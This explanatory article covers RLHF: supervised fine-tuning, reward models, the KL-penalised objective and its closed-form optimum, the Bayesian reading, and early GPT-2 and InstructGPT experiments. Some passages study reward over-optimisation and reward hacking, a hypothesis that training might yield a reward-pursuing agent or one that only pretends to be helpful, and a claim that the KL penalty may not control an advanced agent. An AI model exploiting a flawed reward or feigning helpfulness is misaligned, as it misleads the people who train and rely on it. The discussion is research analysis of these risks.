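# How reward-model training reshapes a pretrained language model

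## The RLHF pipeline, from pretrained model to reward-trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments about which of several responses is better. It begins with a model that already gives every possible response some probability. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on the judgments to score any response. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers used the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and brought it to language models in 2019. It became the usual final stage of training for chat assistants after OpenAI described InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, in 2022.

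The finished model depends on both the starting model and the reward model. Training works on responses that the starting model already produces, and it optimizes the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want.

### A probability for every response

A pretrained model is a raw next-token predictor. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, until it can take any stretch of text and give each possible next token a probability. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

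$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy when viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt.

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of text generated from such a distribution. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model's continuation named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, and later an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, stopped after a two-sentence answer.

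Any single long continuation is very improbable. Thirty tokens, each with probability one half, have a joint probability of about one in a billion, so it is easier to consider groups of similar continuations. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 samples from the pretrained model, 90 run on as web text, 8 give the correct answer and stop, and 2 name the wrong president. The model already gives the correct answer 8 percent of the time, so post-training has to move probability from the first group to the second rather than teach the model who was president.

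### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the pretrained model to imitate good responses. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of such responses and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. SFT keeps the pretraining loss, the negative log probability of each token, but counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

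Imitation raises the probability of each demonstrated text, but the loss doesn't show whether another text would have been worse. The later stages address this limit. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the loss was a poor guide to quality. Their models began to overfit after one pass through the data, but training for more passes, up to 16, still improved both reward-model scores and human ratings.

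This stage has since grown much larger. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, uses 9 million fine-tuning examples from public datasets, many of them written by other language models, and no new human annotation.

### Comparisons and the reward model

People find it easier to judge a response than to write a perfect one, so the next stage collects comparisons. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response mentions Rayleigh scattering, the other refers to light and "the atmosphere and stuff", and an annotator marks the first as better. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each of 33,000 prompts. Today AI systems supply much of this feedback.

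To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained it to output a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training follows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item wins equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns that share into a function of the difference in scores:

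$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the annotator had chosen the vague answer, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly, pushing them toward each other. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, because only the difference matters, so a score has no meaning by itself. For example, when Chang and colleagues ran an open reward model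 over HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, even the preferred responses averaged −4.2, while the rejected ones averaged −8.4.

The reward model can be no more consistent than its labels. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Reward models trained on one group of labelers' rankings predicted that group's choices 72 percent of the time and other labelers' choices 70 percent of the time. Most of the ranked responses came from the SFT model, so the reward model learned to distinguish between the kinds of text that the SFT model tends to write. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations.

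### Training against the reward

The last stage changes the policy. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ r_\phi(x,y) \Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

- $x \sim D$ is a prompt drawn from the training set. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here, without any human labels.
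- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with weights $\theta$, and $y$ is a response that it generates itself.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reward model stays fixed during this stage.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which training starts.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.
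- $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, the price of one nat in units of reward. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference.

The penalty is there because the score is a proxy for quality. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it keeps the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable, and so guards against over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality does not. The direction of the divergence also matters, because, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, it becomes infinite if the policy produces anything to which the reference gives zero probability. Abandoning responses to which the reference gives high probability adds far less to the divergence. If a policy drops half of the reference's probability mass and keeps the other half in its old proportions, the divergence is only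 $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats.

Developers cannot compute the objective over all possible responses, so they estimate its gradient from samples. The policy generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, to get each response's advantage $A$, and moves the weights in the direction

$$A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

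If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5, subtracting their average of 0.5 gives advantages of +1.5, +0.5, 0 and −2.0. The training step raises the probability of the first two responses, leaves the third alone and lowers the probability of the fourth. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the loop repeats.

Under this procedure, the starting distribution also constrains the result in a way that is separate from the penalty, because the update acts only on responses that the policy has generated. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million, a group of 16 samples will almost never contain it, so the reward model will almost never score it. This constraint remains even when $\beta$ is set to zero.

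### The two layers of the prior

Researchers often call the starting distribution the prior. In the usual pipeline it has two layers, the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned reference policy made from it. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference alone. The invented figures for the 2006 president, continued through the later stages, show how different the two distances can be:

| Continuation | Pretrained model | After SFT (reference) | After RL |
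|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on as web text | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Correct answer, then stops | 8% | 94% | 98% |
| Names the wrong president | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Over these three groups, the reward-trained policy lies 0.02 nats from the reference and 2.40 nats from the pretrained model. A claim about how much RLHF changed a model is therefore incomplete without a starting point. Much of the difference users see between a raw model and an assistant can come from imitation, before reward training begins.

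The reference model can be either the SFT model or the pretrained model, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. In long pipelines it may be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, so that each stage's output becomes the next stage's prior. Some experiments skip SFT and have only one layer. The prior also affects the reward side of the objective, because developers commonly build the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy (*Back to Basics*, 2024).

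### Variants and current practice

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds two things to the basic update. Another network, the critic, predicts the remaining reward from a partial response, and this prediction serves as the baseline. PPO also clips the objective so that there is no further gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, from its value when the batch was sampled. Clipping limits each step and works alongside the KL penalty, which limits the policy's total distance from a fixed reference model.

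Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which is often as large as the policy itself. Instead, it subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's score, as in the example with four responses, and then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The division is a drawback when rewards are noisy. Chang and colleagues calculate that one success among 16 attempts receives the same large advantage whether it beat the others by a full point or a tenth of a point, so they left the division out of one stage.

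Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. The RLHF objective has an exact solution that relates the reward to the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80 percent or more of the final performance. He used it for the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but he thinks online reinforcement learning generally performs better, though he calls the evidence mixed.

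In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy's weights. Fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses turns the method into rejection sampling.

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a rule, such as a check of the final answer or a set of software tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had a check that a program could run, so the developers didn't have to train a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. The update and the role of the starting distribution stay the same. But the reward matches the goal much more closely, so findings from this setting may not carry over to learned rewards.

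All of these methods remained in use in 2026, usually in combination. The Rufus-Air pipeline has eight stages. It starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, mostly with rewards that are harder to game, and ends with RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned preference score is the easiest reward to exploit, and running it last shortens the policy's exposure to it. They chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses. RLHF raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts, from 83 to 89 percent on hard prompts and from 39 to 53 percent on creative writing. Another AI model judged the responses, so the gain shows that two automated judges agree, but it doesn't directly show that people approve. *FLOORA* (2026), a model for architectural layouts,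 instead adds a reward-model score and rule-based checks into a single reward.

The status of the KL penalty has changed more than that of any other part of the original recipe. *Back to Basics* called it crucial, because optimizing a reward model without it made the text less coherent. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still included it as of 2026, but that many developers working with verifiable rewards turn it off. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, sets the coefficient to zero. This difference may be because a rule that checks answers leaves less to exploit than a learned score does, but there are exceptions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also trained with no effective penalty, although its reward came from an AI judge grading health answers against a rubric. Conversely, Chang and colleagues kept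 a small penalty while training their model to search the web, because without it the randomness of the policy's choices rose much faster.

For several of the largest open models of 2026, developers add a step after this. They train separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match the specialists' probabilities on its own responses. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

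## The optimum of the RLHF objective

Training changes the policy one batch of samples at a time, but the policy that would maximize the RLHF objective has an exact formula. For each prompt $x$ it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. It is older than RLHF, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) describes it as a known result in control as inference, a field that treats choosing actions as a statistical inference problem. The DPO loss comes from this solution, and the term in $Z(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

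### Deriving the formula

The derivation relies on the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. Each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so the argument can take one prompt at a time and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

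The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and this allows both sums to go under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator sum to $Z$ and not to one. Dividing them by $Z$ turns them into the distribution $\pi^*$ and leaves a constant over:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

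The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. The other term is at most zero, and it equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z$. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives the proof in this form.

The last equation also ranks every other policy by its divergence from $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a policy falls short of the best value by exactly $\beta$ times this divergence, so maximizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from $\pi^*$. The penalty in the objective is a different quantity, which measures divergence from the reference policy.

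Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same result by calculus. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, shows that $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ is the same for every response at the optimum. If one response had a higher value than the rest, moving a little probability to it would raise the objective. Fan's proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive, that the reward has an upper bound, and that the reference policy gives some probability to everything the trained policy can produce.

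### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so B is the best and C is no better than A. But the reward model overrates C, giving the three responses proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

At $\beta = 1$, the exponentials of the proxy rewards are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which sum to 1.69, and dividing by that sum gives 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The same calculation for smaller values of $\beta$ gives the other rows:

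| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 2.07 | 0.31 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 2.98 | 0.01 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The gold reward rises at first, because probability moves from A to B, peaks at a $\beta$ of about 0.84, and then falls as probability moves to C. This is a simple case of over-optimization, and the training algorithm doesn't cause it, since each row is the exact solution of the stated objective.

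A small $\beta$ is harmful here only because of the scoring error. If the reward model had correctly scored C at 0, the optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ would put 96 percent of the probability on B. The size of the error matters less than which response it affects. C starts with a probability of 1 percent, so at $\beta = 1$ it remains the least likely response even with a three-point error.

In the same example, a policy that always answered C would earn a proxy reward of 3, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 4.6 nats. At $\beta = 1$ its objective would be $3 - 4.6 = -1.6$, well below the reference policy's 0.32.

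### Odds, ties and rare responses

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, which is consistent with reward models learning only from score differences. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the same $\beta$ can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

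When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference policy. If the reference policy prefers one phrasing of a correct answer to another by 100 to 1, and both get the same reward, the optimum has the same preference at any $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) traces part of the loss of diversity after training to this property.

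A rare response can become more likely than a common one if its reward is high enough. If all other responses have the same reward, a response needs a lead of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the odds against it to reach a probability of one half. To become as likely as one particular response, it needs a lead over that response of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the odds between the two. The odds of A over C are 70 to 1, and $\ln 70 \approx 4.25$, so C's lead of 3 points makes it more likely than A when $\beta$ is below about 0.71. C becomes more likely than B when $\beta$ is below about 0.59.

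Because the required reward lead grows with the logarithm of the odds against a response, a fairly small lead can overcome even extreme odds. A response with a probability of one in a million needs a lead of about $13.8\beta$, or 1.4 points at $\beta = 0.1$. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 1.4 points means that annotators would prefer the response about four times out of five, which is odds of 4 to 1. The optimum multiplies the reference odds by 4 at $\beta = 1$, but by $4^{10}$, or slightly more than a million, at $\beta = 0.1$. A moderate and possibly mistaken preference can thus offset almost any initial improbability, provided that $\beta$ is small and training finds the optimum.

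A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore describes post-training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. But language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so "within the distribution" rules out very little by itself. Low probability is the more practical limit. According to *SAGE* (2026), which concerns verifiable rewards, the multiplicative form of the optimum explains why unusual lines of reasoning gain only in proportion to their starting probability.

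Conversely, if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto a few responses. The guarantee is weak, because a response's probability can be positive but very small. At $\beta = 0.25$, response A would appear only about once in 2,300 samples. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference supports.

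### The reward as evidence

The RLHF optimum has the same form as a Bayesian update, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as such an update, with the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

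One way to make the likelihood concrete is to add a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal and set the probability of "yes" to $e^{r(y)}$. This requires rewards of zero or less, so we subtract a constant from every score, which doesn't change the optimum. In the three-response example, subtracting 3 gives scores of −3, −2 and 0, so the probability of "yes" is 0.05 for A, 0.14 for B and 1 for C. If a developer draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with its probability of "yes", about 8 in 100 survive. Of the survivors, 41 percent are A, 47 percent are B and 12 percent are C, which is the optimum at $\beta = 1$. Filtering would therefore produce the same distribution as perfect training, but it would discard most of the samples.

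The analogy is looser for other values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the likelihood is raised to the fourth power, as though four independent reward models had given the same score, although there is only one. Developers choose $\beta$ rather than deriving it from the evidence. Fan therefore calls $\pi^*$ a generalized posterior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ a pseudo-likelihood.

Under the Bayesian reading, Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can fail. With a misjudged response such as C, the target itself is wrong, so a better training algorithm would only reach the wrong policy more reliably. The target also doesn't have to come from a graded reward. For example, to stop a dialogue system from cursing, a developer can multiply the reference probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 otherwise, which keeps the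 acceptable texts in their old proportions.

Without the KL penalty, the objective contains only expected reward, which is highest when all the probability sits on the top-scoring response, or on several that tie for the top. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and use it to argue for the penalty. They argue that it is a separate problem from poor exploration or a faulty reward, because a policy with perfect exploration and a perfect reward would still collapse. Researchers had already reported less fluent and less varied text after reward maximization in translation, summarization, dialogue and several other tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward term. It finds that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and so needs careful tuning.

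The forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* describes a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up repeating the word as often as possible, although extra mentions earned nothing. Every text containing "Paris" had the same reward, so the objective permitted this collapse but did not require it, and the way training ran must have contributed.

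Commenters on the forum version mainly disputed whether collapse is a fault. One thought that a model should usually give whichever output looks best, with no randomness, and that developers who want variety should include it in the reward. On this view, staying close to web text is a stopgap. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a statement is true, and that staying close to existing data then protects against optimizing bad feedback. The three-response example can support either side, because the policy without a penalty always gives B if the reward model's scores are correct, but always gives C with the actual scores.

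Korbak (2024) takes the second view in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. He argues that developers will never be certain of having the right reward, and that human text carries much implicit information about what people want, so the prior serves as a safety constraint. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), however, shows theoretically that the KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy. The size of the penalty makes this easier to believe. Always giving a response that has probability $p$ under the reference incurs a penalty of $-\beta \log p$, which is only about $13.8\beta$ even for a one-in-a-million response.

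### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, extended the Bayesian reading into a claim about what kind of system RLHF produces. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world, or at least of the text that the world generates. A prompt sets a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if that text existed. A reward could set a more flexible condition, because it can pick out any text that meets some criterion. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model still predicts text after RLHF, but under a condition that the reward has selected. They worry that training may instead turn the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward.

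Yes-or-no rewards fit the hypothesis best. One example is a reward of 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't. If 10 percent of the reference model's images contain cats, the optimum raises the share to 23 percent at $\beta = 1$ and to 86 percent at $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent and the cat images keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the limit is the reference distribution conditioned on the image containing a cat.

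Other rewards leave the condition ambiguous. Training for helpfulness might select text by a helpful AI, text by an AI that pretends to be helpful, or simply helpful text, and all of these could score equally well. If sincere and pretended helpfulness lead to equally rewarded responses, the optimum keeps the odds the reference policy gave them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that the reward corresponds to a stated condition. They also recommend bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update.

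They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. First, a network that predicts people must contain machinery for modeling how people pursue goals, and reward training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor. Second, a predictor combined with a complicated condition might be harder to encode in a network than an agent with a simple goal, so training might favor the agent. A KL penalty, or pretraining data mixed into the reward training, should help prevent the first failure by forcing the model to keep its general predictive ability.

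The closed-form optimum does not determine whether the trained network is a predictor or an agent, because it fixes the probabilities of responses but not how the network computes them. A predictor and an agent could produce the same responses to every training prompt and behave differently on other prompts. In his thesis, Korbak distinguishes the mathematical result that the objective's maximum is a conditioned version of the base model from the stronger claim about practice that trained policies are best understood as conditional models.

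The hypothesis concerns the pretrained distribution, but the KL penalty is usually measured against the instruction-tuned model, which raises the question of which prior the reward conditions. Hubinger and colleagues see little difficulty here because they consider supervised fine-tuning largely continuous with pretraining, at least when the added data resembles pretraining data and doesn't come from the model itself. Korbak similarly treats each stage's posterior as the prior for the next. A related proposal from 2026, the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, uses characters in place of conditions. As *R$^2$A* (2026) summarizes it, pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many personas, and post-training and context together shape the one it expresses.

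### From the optimum to a trained model

The formula describes the policy after optimization has finished, but developers usually stop long before then. Jacob Hilton, commenting on the forum version of the Bayesian paper, expected that when training changes a policy only a little, any reasonable method of raising the reward while limiting the change would work, including PPO without an explicit KL term. Hubinger and colleagues agree that stopping at a chosen KL acts as an implicit penalty, but they do not believe the formal result still holds.

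In the three-response example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ has a KL divergence of 0.30 nats from the reference, as do many other policies. One of them leaves C at 0.01 and moves probability only from A to B, giving about 0.33 on A and 0.66 on B. Its proxy reward is lower than the optimum's (0.69 against 0.82), but its gold reward is higher (0.66 against 0.47). A short training run that rarely sampled C might end up near such a policy. KL alone therefore doesn't show which responses training has favored, or whether the resulting policy resembles a posterior.

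Practical algorithms also differ from the objective in their details. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares four ways of adding the KL penalty to training and finds that only one gives unbiased gradients of the stated objective. Of the other three, two led to instability or collapse, and the third, which GRPO made popular, was stable but biased. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies another error in GRPO, which omits a correction for samples from a slightly older policy.

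An experiment with reference resets gives more direct evidence that the optimum doesn't determine what training produces. In a reset, the current policy becomes the new reference. In theory, $k$ rounds of this multiply the original reference by $\exp(r/\beta)$ $k$ times, so they have the same optimum as a single run at $\beta/k$. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ would take the three responses to the row for $\beta = 0.5$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirms this equivalence for the reward model's score, but reports that resets achieved a significantly higher true reward than a smaller $\beta$. The difference must come from the path training took. The section on why one reward model can train one policy well and another badly examines such effects.

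A network may also be unable to represent the target posterior $\pi^*$, as Korbak and colleagues note. The formula reweights complete responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To match $\pi^*$ exactly, it must scale the probability of each next token by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's possible continuations. This in effect requires it to predict, from the first token, how the complete response will score.

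When the network cannot represent the target policy, a small $\beta$ can favor a very different one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case for a correct-or-incorrect reward. Suppose that the best varied policy the network can represent is correct 95 percent of the time and lies 2 nats from the reference, while a policy that always gives one memorized correct answer lies 12 nats away. The objective is $0.95 - 2\beta$ for the varied policy and $1 - 12\beta$ for the memorized one, so the memorized policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below 0.005. The exact optimum would have kept the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference. The analysis assumes a verifiable reward, but the argument requires only that some narrow policy has a slightly higher expected reward, so it should also apply to learned rewards.

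Fan's September 2026 paper keeps the Bayesian account but limits its scope. It splits post-training into designing a target posterior, by choosing the reference, reward and $\beta$, and then fitting a network to that target. Fan states that algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates and are not guaranteed to reach the closed-form optimum. The paper claims an equivalence only between objectives and the general form of their updates.

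Fan describes the fitting step as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which penalizes the network for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the target. The derivation above gives the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalizes it for giving high probability to responses that are unlikely under the target. Both are zero when the network matches the target, but minimizing them can give different policies when it cannot. Fan's form is exact for supervised fine-tuning on samples from the reference policy weighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, while the reverse form, used by Korbak and colleagues, is exact for reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples.

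Fan also compared the directions in which different algorithms moved the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the samples came from a distribution anchored to the reference model, PPO and GRPO moved the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 in all three runs. Without the anchor, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Reward-weighted fine-tuning moved in a different direction from GRPO even with anchored samples, with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Fan attributes this to the different granularity of the training signals, though the direction of the divergence may also contribute. The measurements cover only the last two layers of one model.

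In another of Fan's tests, on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, the same model at first received almost no training signal. It had 1,024 tokens to think and answer, and only 0.6 percent of its responses contained an answer the checker could read. In 99.2 percent of the sample groups, every response received the same reward, so there was nothing to reinforce. Turning off the thinking mode and allowing 2,048 tokens raised the share of readable answers to 85 percent and cut the share of groups without a signal to 60 percent. The objective had a well-defined optimum in both settings, but the samples in the first gave almost no information about where it was.

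## The first systems: GPT-2, summarization and InstructGPT

OpenAI developed the RLHF recipe for language models in three projects, published in 2019, 2020 and 2022. All three used a reward model and a KL penalty, and their results help separate what the models had learned in pretraining from what the reward added. The models are long out of date, and later developers have changed parts of the recipe. Some have dropped the KL penalty.

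### GPT-2 and the first experiments

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue book excerpts, one with positive sentiment and one with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each comparison, a labeler picked the best of four outputs.

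The style tasks needed little feedback. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original in 88 percent of cases for sentiment and 86 percent for description, and training on 20,000 gave no clear improvement over that. GPT-2 could presumably already write cheerful or descriptive prose, so the reward only had to make such prose more common. The labelers judged style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

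Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

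The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, limited to 20 percent in either direction. With a target of 10 nats and a current divergence of 12, the error is 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2 percent. This is the largest increase possible in one update, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. The summarization runs used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

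The team also checked how close training came to the closed-form optimum. Using a smaller GPT-2 and a known reward, they estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After 2 million training episodes, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

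The summarization models were trained on up to 60,000 comparisons and mostly learned to copy. When reward training started directly from the pretrained model, the summaries copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. When it started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, those figures were 6 and 30 percent. Labelers rated each policy's outputs while it trained, so the two reward models also differed, but the gap in copying is large enough to suggest that the starting model determined much of the outcome.

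Ziegler and colleagues attribute the copying to the pretrained model, which already copied sometimes and was accurate when it did. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so training reinforced copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while the pretrained model was accurate on 6 of each. But reward training had not made the models paraphrase accurately. The model that started from supervised fine-tuning paraphrased more, and was accurate on only 11 Reddit posts and 20 news articles.

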